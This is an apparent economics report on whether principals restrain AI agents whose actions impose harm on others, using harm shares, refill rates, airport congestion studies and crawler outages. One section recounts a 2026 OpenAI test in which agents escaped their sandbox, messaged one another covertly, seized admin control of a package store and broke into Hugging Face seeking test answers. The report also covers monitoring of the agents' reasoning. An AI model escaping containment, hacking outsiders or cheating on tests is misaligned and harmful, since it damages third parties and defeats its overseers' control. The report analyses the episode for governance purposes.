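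For the booking system, the equivalent is Schelling's k, the number of assistants that must hold back together before their owners gain. With 1,000 assistants, k stays at 31 if each aggressive assistant still does 0.1 of harm to every other, and rises to 301 if the total harm each one does stays at 10. So when the harm to each member does not shrink, a large group is more likely to include a principal, or a few that know one another, with enough assistants to gain from restraint. But because principals can hold back only their own assistants, Oliver and Marwell's argument is a better guide to whether any principal will restrain its agents than to how much harm will remain.

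*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) challenges Olson even where the benefit is divided. In its model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The result depends on how fast the cost of effort rises as one person does more. Suppose many groups compete for a prize of fixed size that the winners split equally, and one group has 400 members and another has 100. Each member of the larger group stands to win a quarter as much as a member of the smaller one. If the cost rises with the square of effort, each makes a quarter as much effort, and the two groups' totals are equal. If it rises with the cube, each makes roughly half as much effort, and the larger group's total is about twice as big.

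More precisely, Esteban and Ray use the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1 percent. It is 1 if cost rises with the square of effort and 2 if it rises with the cube. When the elasticity is above 1, larger groups win more often, even if the whole prize has to be divided among their members. When it is below 1, they win more often if the part of the prize that doesn't have to be divided accounts for a large enough share of the prize's value to each member, at least 1 minus the elasticity. But if the prize is fully divided, each member of a larger group still ends up with less than a member of a smaller one.

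In the booking example, each restrained assistant gives up 3 however many others its owner restrains. Olson's conclusion about divided goods is safest when the loss is constant like this. In practice, each further step of restraint may lose more than the last, because an assistant's hundredth repeat request is probably worth almost nothing to its user, while the first might secure the table. A principal that bears 1 percent of the harm would then drop the requests worth less to it than a hundredth of the damage they do. Each small principal would give up very little, but in a large group these concessions could add up. Esteban and Ray's result is a reason to measure how the loss from restraint rises before assuming that small principals contribute nothing.

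*Group size effects in public goods provision* (1988) reports that, in an experiment with human subjects, larger groups did worse when each member's return from the public good fell as the group grew. It found no support for an effect of group size alone.

### What to count

Olson accepted that a group whose members differ greatly in size is more likely to get some of a collective good than a group with the same number of equal-sized members. An unequal group can also do better than a smaller equal one. In the booking system, 41 principals show some restraint if one of them runs 60 assistants, but ten equal-sized firms show none unless they coordinate.

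The number to look for is therefore the harm that one more aggressive agent does to the largest member, meaning the principal that bears the most harm, which may not be the one with the most agents. When every agent suffers equally, this harm is the number of agents the principal controls multiplied by the harm to each, so the size of the group and the principal's share of it aren't needed. If this harm exceeds the principal's gain, the principal will hold back, however large the group is. If it doesn't, the next largest members are worth checking too, because they may also have less to gain from aggression.

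## Measuring how much of the harm returns to the principal

A principal's loss equals its number of agents times the harm to each only when the harm falls on agents and affects them all equally. Much of the harm that agents do falls on people who have no agent. How much of that harm returns to the principal depends on those people's relationship to the principal and whether they can make it pay.

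In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), the economist Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which is whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also considers its effects on everyone else. An assistant that floods the booking system for its user is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Better engineering can help with direct alignment, but social misalignment usually comes from a conflict between one party's goals and the group's, so they look to governance to resolve it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, cites their distinction and models private investors who ignore the risk that their own AI adds to everybody else's. The harm share shows how far the two kinds of alignment diverge for a particular operator.

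### Sorting the harm by where it lands

Suppose a travel firm's agents reserve hotel rooms, and an aggressive agent holds a dozen rooms for each customer and cancels eleven at the last minute. As in the booking system, one more aggressive agent gains its principal 3 units and does 10 units of harm, but the harm here falls in five places.

| Where the harm lands | Total harm | Part the firm bears | Part others bear |
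|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's other agents, which find the rooms taken | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| The firm's customers, whose bookings fall through | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hotels, which end up with empty rooms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival travel firms | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Travellers who book by telephone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The firm's harm share is 35 percent. The threshold is 30 percent, so it holds back, but only by a margin of 0.5.

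The firm bears all of the harm to its other agents, because it owns both the agent that hoards the rooms and the agents that then find none. It bears harm to its customers only to the extent that they cancel, claim refunds or go elsewhere. Complaints are a poor measure of this, since a customer who complains and stays costs the firm very little.

The hotels pass half of their loss back by charging the firm more. But a counterparty's reaction can cost the firm more than the original harm. If the hotels lost 2 and then cancelled contracts worth 6 to the firm, that row would total 8, with 6 falling on the firm. So the amount to estimate is the firm's profit on the dealings at risk, multiplied by the chance of losing them. The counterparty's own loss matters mainly because it affects that chance.

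Some counterparties can't leave. If the hotels got most of their guests through the firm, they might have to put up with the empty rooms, and the firm would bear 2.5 instead of 3.5 and choose to be aggressive. Growth can therefore raise or lower the share of the harm that a firm bears. A firm with more agents does more of the harm to itself, but its counterparties may also come to depend on it too much to push back. Counting its agents measures only the first effect.

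Rivals lose 3, but 1 of that is business that moves to the firm, so the total harm in that row is 2 and the firm's part of it is −1. This gain belongs in the harm share, not the private gain, because it exists only if the rivals are worse off. It can outweigh everything else. A newcomer with a single agent has no other agents to disrupt, and perhaps no customers or hotel contracts to protect. If it still wins 1 unit of business from its rivals' trouble, its harm share is −10 percent, and making its agent aggressive is worth 3 + 1 = 4. It would hoard rooms even if the hoarding itself lost money, as long as the loss was below 1. Some economists suspect that dominant airlines similarly tolerate delays at their own hubs to keep rivals out.

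Harm to outsiders counts in this measure only when someone makes it cause the firm a loss. Courts and regulators can do this, as can newspapers if a story drives away customers or staff. Liability law is designed to do it. The estimate is again the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, and for most small harms to strangers the probability is close to zero.

The same party can appear in more than one row, since a company may be the principal's supplier in one market and its rival in another. It therefore helps to sort each loss by how it returns to the principal rather than by who suffers it first.

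Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance binds the agents, and an analyst can use these tiers to make a rough first guess at how much harm returns to the principal. Where one organisation governs every agent, most harm between agents falls on that organisation. In what they call federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and the others may be able to penalise or exclude a member that does harm. The open internet has no central authority, so harm returns to the principal only by accident or through outside pressure. The guess depends on the agents staying in their tier.

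### Delay, and the person who decides

Harm that returns late counts for less. On the booking system, the firm with 40 assistants gains 3 and loses 4 for each one it makes aggressive. If the loss came a year later and the firm discounted future money at 10 percent a year, it would count as about 3.6, and the firm would still restrain its assistants. Its choice would change only if the delay were longer than three years.

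Uncertainty about whether the harm will return to the firm matters more than how long it takes to return. Some harm returns without anyone tracing it, as when a firm's assistants slow one another down, but fines and lost customers usually require someone to work out who was responsible. If the whole loss of 4 depended on the firm being identified, the firm would act aggressively whenever it thought the chance of discovery was below 75 percent.

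The person who sets the limit often has a shorter time horizon than the firm. Suppose 1 of the 4 shows up in this quarter's results and the other 3 next year, when customers decide whether to renew. A manager judged on quarterly results sees a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, so the harm share is 40 percent for the firm but 10 percent for the manager. Something similar happens between departments. If the purchasing team's agents slow down a service that the sales team relies on, the firm bears all of that harm and the purchasing team may bear none.

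A firm can narrow this gap by charging the expected loss to the team at the time of the decision. That requires an honest estimate of the loss, which the team itself is usually best placed to make.

### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own service

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. In July some of them got out and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their test questions.

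OpenAI did not want this episode. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and adds that the agents' cheating did not raise their scores. The private gain from the aggression was therefore about zero, and the case cannot show whether a principal that bears a given share of the harm will choose restraint. But it does show how much harm returned to a large principal, how fast, and by which routes.

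OpenAI did choose how closely to watch its agents. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for such monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company won't bill its customers for this. The saving from leaving these tests unmonitored is the closest thing to a private gain in this case.

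Before the agents reached anyone else, they overloaded one of OpenAI's own services. The company hosted a copy of a software package store so that agents could install packages without going online. Because OpenAI ran both the agents and the service, this case resembles the booking system with only one principal, and nearly all of the harm should have counted for OpenAI.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how the company reacted at each stage. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents in the package store, and some internet access that the rules did not allow. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of the tests. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' heavy use caused the store to fail. The next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator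 control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. By July 6 the company had removed the shared login from new work and limited the kinds of requests that agents could send. Testing resumed on July 7.

OpenAI let the run continue for a week after the alert, and restricted its agents within about two days of the outage. This timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI acted because it had begun to bear the harm itself. OpenAI described the new limits as a response to the security breach, not the overload, and said that the leaders handling the outage had not seen the significance of the agents' messages. The sequence of events would have been the same whether OpenAI was unaware of the harm or indifferent to it.

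The two are hard to separate when making predictions, because a firm has alarms on its own systems and none on other people's. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and no alarm at OpenAI linked them to the break-in. On July 17, after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. OpenAI's own response began only after a July 19 alert about activity on its internal systems, and it linked the agents to the break-in the next day.

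The June 27 advice also shows how the team's interests can differ from the firm's. Stopping the run would have held up colleagues' work that week, while the harm from letting it continue came later and fell on the whole company. OpenAI has not said what the on-call staff weighed, and they may simply have misjudged the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed several warning signs and failed to act on them during this period. OpenAI has since changed the default for the most severe alerts, and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

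### What came back from the Hugging Face intrusion

Most of the direct damage outside OpenAI fell on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, agents ran commands on 41 of its production machines, obtained some internal data and login credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and had staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which spread a little of the burden over a very large number of people. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used an account belonging to a customer of another service.

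The incident did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers or the products they use, so a table like the travel firm's would show zero for customer losses, the row that matters most to many companies. The incident harmed OpenAI in other ways.

The harm that returned to OpenAI soonest was damage to its own research systems, parts of which it had to rebuild. The expense of the investigation came next. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of processor time on it by early August, which three infrastructure experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. She notes that this may have come out of the existing research budget. If so, it was not an extra expense, but OpenAI still lost the research that the processors would otherwise have done.

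OpenAI's largest loss was probably delay. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on July 25. On August 18 it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

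Not all of this delay can be attributed to the incident. OpenAI said it also slowed down because of early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it might have paused for that reason alone.

Whether the pause counts as harm to OpenAI or as something it gave up through restraint depends on when the decision was made. For someone deciding in June whether to stop the test, a later pause was a loss that harm might bring, so it belonged in OpenAI's share of the harm. By August, pausing was itself an act of restraint, and the delay was what OpenAI gave up. Counting the pause as both makes OpenAI look more exposed than it is.

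Less of the harm to Hugging Face returned to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full record of what the agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power to help his company's community build defences. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, and nothing obliged it to. Paying would also have set a price for a kind of accident that is likely to happen again. Hugging Face had not sued. Because OpenAI was a customer, Hugging Face might in principle have responded as the hotels do, by charging more or ending the relationship, but losing one supplier would probably not have hurt OpenAI much.

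A proper estimate of the harm share would need Hugging Face's repair bill and the value of the delayed research, and neither company has published its figure. Dividing the cost of the investigation by that cost plus the $100 million gives a share of between 4 and 13 percent, but this range means very little. The $100 million was a request for a public programme, not an estimate of the damage, and the investigation was only part of what OpenAI lost.

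The lawsuits took longer to arrive, and whatever they end up costing OpenAI will come later still. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued on September 29, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The group wants the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the case is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued on November 16, four months after the intrusion. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public and alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over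 the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so harm that would otherwise return to it years later could affect it sooner. Investors who expect lawsuits and lost trust will pay less for the shares now, and Forlini expects the company's handling of the incident to affect its listing price. A lower price would cost employees and executives who hold shares money, so for a while the people running the company had more reason to count the delayed harm than those at a company with no planned sale.

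How much of the harm returns to a principal also depends on whether the harm is traced to it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible. It would probably have found out, since the name OpenAI uses for its package store appeared in Hugging Face's records, and OpenAI came forward within days. An operator that left fewer traces and stayed quiet might have borne only the cost of cleaning up its own systems. OpenAI expects other models, including ones that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon.

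### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

The crawlers that knocked small code-hosting sites offline are at the other extreme. Willis and colleagues describe the outages as accidental, although the crawlers' combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack. Operators can still change how fast their crawlers run, so the share of the harm that operators bear affects how much care they take.

Very little of the harm returns to the operator by any of the five routes. Its customers use a language model months later and cannot know which sites went down while the company was collecting its data. The site sells the operator nothing, so it is hardly a counterparty. If it blocks the crawler, the operator loses one small site out of an enormous number. Rival crawlers also lose access during an outage, which if anything slightly helps an operator that already has its copy. The people who run the site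 and the programmers who use it are outsiders to the operator.

The only significant harm to the operator is that its own crawler can't download from a site that is down. This may give it a reason to slow down, but only until the copy is complete. An operator that expects its competitors to bring the site down, or the site to start blocking crawlers, has a reason to go faster and finish before that happens.

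Running more of the agents does little to make a principal restrain them when most of the harm falls on others. Suppose an outage does 10 units of harm, of which 1 falls on the crawlers collectively and 9 on the site and its users. A company that ran every crawler in the world would bear only 1 of those units, a harm share of 10 percent. If crawling at full speed gained it 3 units, it would not slow down, because the harm it bore would be less than the gain.

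OpenAI suffered consequences after its incident that these crawler operators largely escaped, although both harmed outsiders by accident. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's agents also damaged OpenAI, and the rest comes from who was harmed and how visibly. Hugging Face is well known and could investigate and publicise what had happened, and its attacker was a single company that the press and the courts could pursue. A small site overloaded by several anonymous crawlers can't easily show which of them caused the outage, and each operator can truthfully say that its traffic alone would not have caused it.

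### Governments

A government that acts for its citizens can combine most of the rows in the travel firm's table, because its suppliers, its critics and people it has never dealt with are all among those it serves. If a tax office's agents slow down a national booking portal, the government's harm share is close to 100 percent.

Even a government that is indifferent to its citizens loses tax revenue when they lose income. If it collects a quarter of what they earn, it bears about a quarter of their lost earnings. Suppose acting aggressively would gain the government 3 and reduce citizens' earnings by 10. A government that collects a quarter would lose 2.5 in revenue and act aggressively, while one that collects a third would lose 3.3 and hold back. An indifferent government bears none of the harm that doesn't reduce earnings, such as wasted evenings or lost privacy, unless voters punish it.

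Divisions between teams and delays before harm appears are problems here too. The tax office has its own budget and targets, so it may care little about delays at the health ministry. A minister who expects to move on after the next election has less reason than a permanent official to count harm that will appear in five years.

A government bears little of the harm its agents do abroad. If its agents overload code-hosting sites worldwide, and the sites' users are spread in proportion to population, its harm share is its country's share of the world's population. No country has as much as a fifth, so none would reach a threshold of 30 percent. The same ministry, with the same motives, might therefore restrain its agents on a national service and let them run at full speed on foreign ones.

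A government may even count a hostile state's losses as a gain, as a firm may with a rival's, which makes its effective harm share negative. Harm done abroad returns to the government mostly through other governments' retaliation, sanctions or withdrawal of cooperation. Small countries can usually threaten less, so a harm share estimated from dealings with powerful neighbours may not hold elsewhere.

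## Predicting how smaller principals respond

When the large firm on the booking system restrains its 40 assistants, the owners of the other 60 carry on as before, because their assistants were already aggressive. But if a real service speeds up, some people who had gone back to the telephone may return, and assistants that were sending one request a minute may start sending two. Part of the harm the firm avoided then comes back, although the firm has still given up its whole gain.

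### Adding the refill rate to the test

The fringe is the many small principals who each bear almost none of the harm they cause. When a large principal's restraint avoids some harm, the fringe adds back a fraction of it, called the refill rate, r. If r is 25 percent, the fringe adds one unit of harm for every four the principal avoids. The principal keeps only 1 − r of the benefit, so restraint is in its interest when s × H × (1 − r) is greater than g.

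When the firm with 40 assistants restrains one, it avoids 4 units of damage and loses 3 units, so it stops restraining them once the refill rate passes 25 percent. Without refilling, restraining all 40 leaves the firm 40 units better off. Ten new aggressive assistants, each doing the firm 4 units of damage, would cancel that gain, and an eleventh would leave the firm worse off than if it had restrained none.

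| Refill rate | Firm with 40 assistants: value of restraining one | Firm with 60 | Platform with 95 | Threshold share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 30% |
| 25% | 0 | 1.5 | 4.13 | 40% |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 1.75 | 60% |
| 70% | −1.8 | −1.2 | −0.15 | 100% |
| 100% | −3 | −3 | −3 | none |

The threshold share is now g / (H × (1 − r)). Once the refill rate r passes 70 percent, restraint leaves even a principal that owns every agent on the service today worse off, because the new harm comes from agents that haven't arrived yet.

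Whether a large principal restrains its agents depends on the refill rate it expects. A firm that overlooks how smaller principals will respond will restrain its assistants, see the delays return and then loosen the limits, so a few months of restraint are weak evidence that the restraint will last. If a firm wrongly expects a high refill rate, it may never try restraint.

### When the rate is low and when it is high

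The rate is close to zero when small principals are already doing all the harm they can. If each of the 60 other assistants sends as many requests as the system accepts from one account, and everyone who wants a table already has an assistant, nobody is left to use the capacity the firm frees.

Other users offset close to 100 percent of the firm's restraint when anyone can join and many people are about to. Suppose people use the booking system as long as the delay costs them less than telephoning, which costs 6. The cost of the delay then rises to 6, and if the firm holds back, newcomers arrive until it reaches 6 again. The same happens when slots are scarce. If a server accepts 500 requests a minute and turns the rest away, any slot the firm leaves empty goes to the next in line. The Australian study's warning that unscrupulous counterparties will extract more than a restrained organisation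 fits such cases best.

Most services lie in between, because people differ in how much they want to use them. Suppose the delay from each additional aggressive assistant lowers the service's value to every user by 0.1, and each newcomer values the service 0.3 less than the one before. The refill rate is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25 percent. Withdrawing one aggressive assistant shortens the delay and draws people in, but each arrival lengthens it again and the next person in line is less keen. If every newcomer valued the service equally, the 0.3 would be zero and the rate would be 100 percent. *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?* (Brueckner and Van Dender, 2007) derives a similar formula for airlines.

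In their model the refill rate also rises if the large principal's lost customers go to its small rivals. Suppose restraining each assistant sends enough business to these rivals to raise the next newcomer's value by 0.1. The numerator becomes 0.2 and the refill rate 50 percent, which is too high for the firm with 40 assistants.

The refill rate can also be negative. Some agents resend a request when the first gets no answer, so a faster system would receive fewer requests from them. At a refill rate of −50 percent, the firm with 20 assistants would save 2 × 1.5 = 3 by restraining one, which equals what it gives up.

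### Why economists study airports

Economists have argued since the 1990s about whether large airlines limit the delay they cause their own flights, and much of the argument concerns what this report calls the refill rate. At most US airports, airlines may schedule as many flights as they like, and planes queue for the runway in the order they are ready. One more flight at a busy hour delays the planes behind it, and at a hub, where an airline's passengers change planes, many of those planes belong to the same airline.

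Molnar (2013), in *Congesting the commons*, gives the example of Newark in June 2007. Airlines scheduled an average of 62 departures between 8 and 9 in the morning, but no more than 48 planes left in that hour on any day. Continental Airlines scheduled 79 percent of the airport's flights, so its planes were mostly queuing behind one another.

Judging by its share alone, Continental looks like a principal that should have held back. It might not have done so because it gained more from bunching its flights than it lost to its own delays, because it expected rivals to take any places it gave up, or because it ignored the delay. All three would produce the same queue, so the debate has been hard to settle.

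### Evidence that large airlines count their own delay

The first side reasons that an airline with most of an airport's flights bears most of the delay from adding another flight, and will therefore add fewer at busy times. If so, an airport dominated by one airline should have shorter delays than an airport with the same traffic but no dominant airline. Researchers measure dominance with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the airlines' shares of flights. The index is 1 if one airline has every flight and 0.33 if three have equal shares.

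The economist Jan Brueckner set out the theory in 2002 and tested it with 1999 data from 25 delay-prone US airports. *Causes and Effects of Air Traffic Delays* (Bilotkach and Lakew, 2019) gives his estimate as 17,093 fewer delayed flights a year for each one-point rise in the index, so a rise of 0.1 would go with about 1,700 fewer. For comparison, the average large US airport in that paper's data had about 26,000 flights a year that arrived at least 15 minutes late.

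The largest study on this side is Mayer and Sinai's *Network Effects, Congestion Externalities, and Air Traffic Delays* (2003), which covers more than 66 million flights at over 250 US airports from 1988 to 2000. They measured delay as travel time beyond the shortest feasible time on the route, because airlines can hide delay by padding their timetables. A 0.2 rise in the concentration index was associated with travel times 0.3 to 1.4 minutes shorter per flight, depending on whether they controlled for fixed differences between airports.

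Hubs had a larger effect in the other direction. Compared with flights at other airports, flights leaving a hub took up to 7.2 minutes longer and flights arriving at one took up to 4.5 minutes longer. Most of this extra time fell on the hub airline's own flights. Mayer and Sinai argue that connections make a hub airline's private gain unusually large. An airline that already links a hub to 50 cities creates about 100 new connecting routes by adding one more city. Passengers dislike long waits between flights, so the airline bunches its arrivals and departures and accepts the queue. If they are right, a dominant airline can cause a lot of delay even when it takes all of its own delay into account.

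Mayer and Sinai also found that smaller airlines at hubs spread their flights fairly evenly over the day. The correlation between the density of their flights and the density of the hub airline's flights was −0.05. If the smaller airlines had been rushing to fill the gaps in the hub airline's schedule, we might expect a much more negative correlation, although those gaps also fall at times that are less useful to passengers. Mayer and Sinai suggest that small airlines can't easily move flights because most of those planes are flying to or from the airline's own hub and have a schedule to meet there.

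Ater (2010), in *Internalization of Congestion at U.S. Hub Airports*, examined how a dominant airline might hold back. The study covers 16 US hubs in October 2000 and only the "banks", the busy periods when a hub airline bunches its arrivals or departures. A one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's concentration lengthened arriving banks by 7.7 minutes and departing banks by 5.6 minutes, so the same number of planes used the runway over a longer period. Delays fell by an average of 0.75 minutes per arriving flight and 0.4 minutes per departing flight.

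Concentration might be higher at some airports for reasons that also affect the length of banks, such as the number of connecting passengers. To allow for this, Ater predicted concentration from the airlines' long-term leases on airport gates. The estimate therefore depends mainly on differences between only 16 airports. Ater also assumes that airlines choose their schedules at the same time and take each other's as given. The study can therefore show that dominant airlines spread out their flights, but not how their rivals would have responded to a large gap.

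### Evidence that a fringe removes the incentive

The economist Joseph Daniel, who first raised the possibility that airlines might consider the delay they cause their own flights, concluded in 1995 that they don't act on it. If a dominant airline moves flights out of a busy period, small airlines move theirs in, and the queue is as long as before. Brueckner (2009), who is on the other side of the debate, accepts in *Airport Congestion Management* that if small airlines respond this way, a dominant airline that seems to ignore the delay it causes itself is acting rationally.

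Daniel tested this at Minneapolis–St. Paul, where Northwest Airlines was dominant. He simulated the runway queue over the day as it would be if Northwest limited its own delay, and compared the simulated peaks with those in the actual traffic. The actual peaks were sharper than the simulated ones, and a model in which every airline ignored the delay it caused fitted better.

Daniel and Harback (2008), in *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays?*, extended the method to 27 major US airports. They estimated landing and take-off delays for every minute of peak travel days. They then used queuing models to separate the delay each plane suffered from the delay it imposed on its own airline's other planes and on other airlines. Their statistical tests largely rejected the model in which dominant airlines take account of the delays they impose on their own planes,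 and did not reject the model in which they ignore those delays. Brueckner and Van Dender note that the results favour the first model at a few of the airports. According to Silva, Verhoef and van den Berg (2012), in *Airlines' Strategic Interactions and Airport Pricing in a Dynamic Bottleneck Model*, a model with a large airline that moves first and a competitive fringe that responds best fitted most of the hubs.

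These tests compare how well the models fit, so they don't give an effect in minutes to compare with Mayer and Sinai's. Their results also depend on the model's assumptions about airlines' preferences. Molnar points out that Daniel's method assumes that all flights leaving an airport in a given period have the same ideal departure time, whichever airline runs them. But a hub airline that has just landed thirty planes has a much stronger reason to send another out at 8:30 than an airline with no connecting passengers. We would expect sharp peaks from the hub airline even if no rival would ever take its place in the peak. So the peaks attributed to the fringe may really have come from the hub airline's high private gain from flying at those times.

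### A model that produces both results

Brueckner and Van Dender showed that both conclusions follow from one model under different assumptions about how rivals respond. In the model, two airlines share a congested airport, and passengers will pay less for a flight when delays are longer.

In the first version, each airline treats the other's number of flights as fixed. It therefore counts only the delay to its own flights, as Brueckner had argued. An airline with 70 percent of the flights, roughly Delta's position in Atlanta in 2009, counts 70 percent of the delay.

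In the second version, one airline moves first and the other adjusts. The second airline replaces at least half of the flights that the first one cuts, and exactly half if each extra flight adds the same delay. So a sizable rival can also replace much of what a large principal gives up. On the booking system, the firm with 40 assistants would go aggressive if its rivals replaced half of what it gave up. The mid-sized firm there can't respond this way, though, because all 20 of its assistants are already aggressive.

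In the third version, a fringe of carriers takes the place of the second airline, and each treats the level of delay as beyond its control. They add flights until delay eliminates the profit from adding another. This happens at a fixed total number of flights, so the fringe replaces every flight the large airline cuts, a refill rate of 100 percent. A carrier with few flights at that airport belongs to the fringe even if it is large elsewhere. Likewise, a large company that runs only a few agents on a given service would belong to the fringe there.

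The third result weakens if passengers don't see the airlines as interchangeable. The fringe then has to cut its fares to fill more planes, so it stops before replacing all the lost flights. Brueckner and Van Dender think that airline seats are close to a commodity, despite frequent-flier schemes, so the fringe would replace most of the lost flights. But they call it "unclear" whether the smallest airlines can each be small enough to ignore their own effect on delays and together be large enough to cancel out a dominant airline's cuts.

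### Hub airlines that may want the queue

Molnar studied individual scheduling decisions, using data on 27,602 flights between 31 US airports on four Wednesdays in 2007. For each flight, Molnar calculated how much delay it would cause the airline's own planes in each quarter-hour when the airline could have scheduled it.

A simple comparison would mislead, because airlines schedule many flights at popular hours and so would appear to like delay. Molnar partly avoided this problem by using the weather. Fog and low cloud cut runway capacity at predictable hours, which differ between airports and seasons, so an extra flight causes more delay at some times for reasons unrelated to passenger demand. An airline that simply disliked delay would avoid those times.

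Away from their hubs, airlines tended to avoid flight times that would delay their own planes. If a flight in a given quarter-hour would cause 15 more minutes of delay to the airline's own planes, the chance of the airline choosing that quarter-hour fell by 1.17 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. With the same added delay, the chance rose by 1.25 points at hubs the airline dominated and by 1.41 points at hubs where it had a smaller share. The hub figures come from a fuller version of the model, in which the effect away from hubs is weaker.

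Molnar offers two readings. In one, hub airlines use the queue to keep rivals out of the most attractive hours. In the milder one, they keep flights in busy periods because they expect rivals to fill any gap, which airport researchers call the backfill problem. In both, the airline takes its own delay into account but expects to lose more by making room for rivals.

The first reading adds a loss to a large principal's calculation. Suppose each newcomer to the booking system also takes 1 unit of business from the firm with 40 assistants. At a refill rate of r, the firm then loses r units for each assistant it restrains, in addition to the 3 it already gives up, so it stops restraining them at 20 percent instead of 25.

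Molnar calls the results preliminary, and the outcome of one check on them depends on the model used. If hub airlines wanted to deter rivals, they should add delay mainly at the times rivals value most. In the main model, this pattern appears only at the hubs they dominate, but in a simpler version it appears only at the other hubs. Bilotkach and Lakew also argue that the queue deters rivals only if they believe the airline won't later remove the flights, and airlines usually revise schedules twice a year. Molnar replies in effect that airlines fix schedules 6 to 18 months ahead and then sell tickets, which makes cancelling expensive.

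I think the most direct evidence of refilling in this literature is a case in a footnote by Molnar. The US aviation regulator lifted its limits on flights at Chicago O'Hare in 2002, and delays did not rise at first because traffic had fallen after the attacks of September 2001. When traffic recovered from 2004, the regulator persuaded United and American to cut flights voluntarily, but new entrants undermined the cuts, and the regulator brought the limits back in August 2006. Voluntary restraint by two large principals failed there when many others wanted to use the runways. In 2002, when demand was weak, American and other hub airlines had begun to spread out their flights to save money, and Ater reports that this reduced delays.

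### Where the airport evidence leans

Bilotkach and Lakew reviewed this work and judged that it leans towards the view that dominant airlines take into account the delay they cause their own flights. Besides the US studies, they cite Santos and Robin's work on European airports from 2000 to 2004 and a study of low-cost airlines entering the Brazilian market. In their own analysis of 232 US airports between 1993 and 2009, however, they found "little robust support" for the hypothesis.

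The study first repeated Brueckner's test on the same 25 airports. In 1999, more concentrated airports again had fewer delayed flights, and the effect was larger than the one he found. In 1994 there was almost no relationship, but in 2004 and 2009 more concentrated airports had more delayed flights. The study then followed each airport over time. At large airports, a 10 percent rise in concentration went with about 2.5 percent more delayed flights. Delays did vary less at large and medium-sized airports as concentration rose, and the share that airlines attributed to their own operations fell, but by less than half a percent for the same rise in concentration.

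Some of the disagreement comes from how studies measure delay. Bilotkach and Lakew measured it against the timetable, and they note that an earlier study reversed Mayer and Sinai's conclusion by doing the same. They argue that this measure should not have hidden a real effect, because an airline that allowed for its own congestion would schedule longer flight times, and its flights would then look more punctual.

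I think the evidence leans towards internalization, but only slightly. Even the favourable studies find effects of about a minute per flight for large differences in concentration, much less than the effect of hubs. A prediction based only on Continental's 79 percent share of flights would have been badly wrong about Newark. The variation between years and airports is also roughly what we would expect if the refill rate rises and falls with demand, although none of these studies measured that rate.

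### Estimating the refill rate for AI agents

For agents, an operator with traffic records can often measure the refill rate more directly than economists could at airports. The simplest way is to look at times when something that affected only the large principal's agents, such as an outage or a software update, cut their traffic. If the principal's load falls by 40 units and everyone else's rises by 6, the refill rate is 6/40, or 15 percent. This figure is likely to be too low, because a short outage measures only how existing users respond, and new ones need time to notice. A public holiday doesn't work because it reduces everyone's traffic at once.

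The large firm can also run the city-by-city trial described earlier for longer. At first, the trial gives −1 as the value of one more aggressive assistant, because the small principals haven't yet reacted. If that value is −0.4 after three months, the firm's saving from restraint has fallen from 4 to 3.4, a refill rate of 15 percent. The trial overstates the refill rate if small principals move their agents to the cities where the firm holds back, which they couldn't do if it restrained its assistants everywhere.

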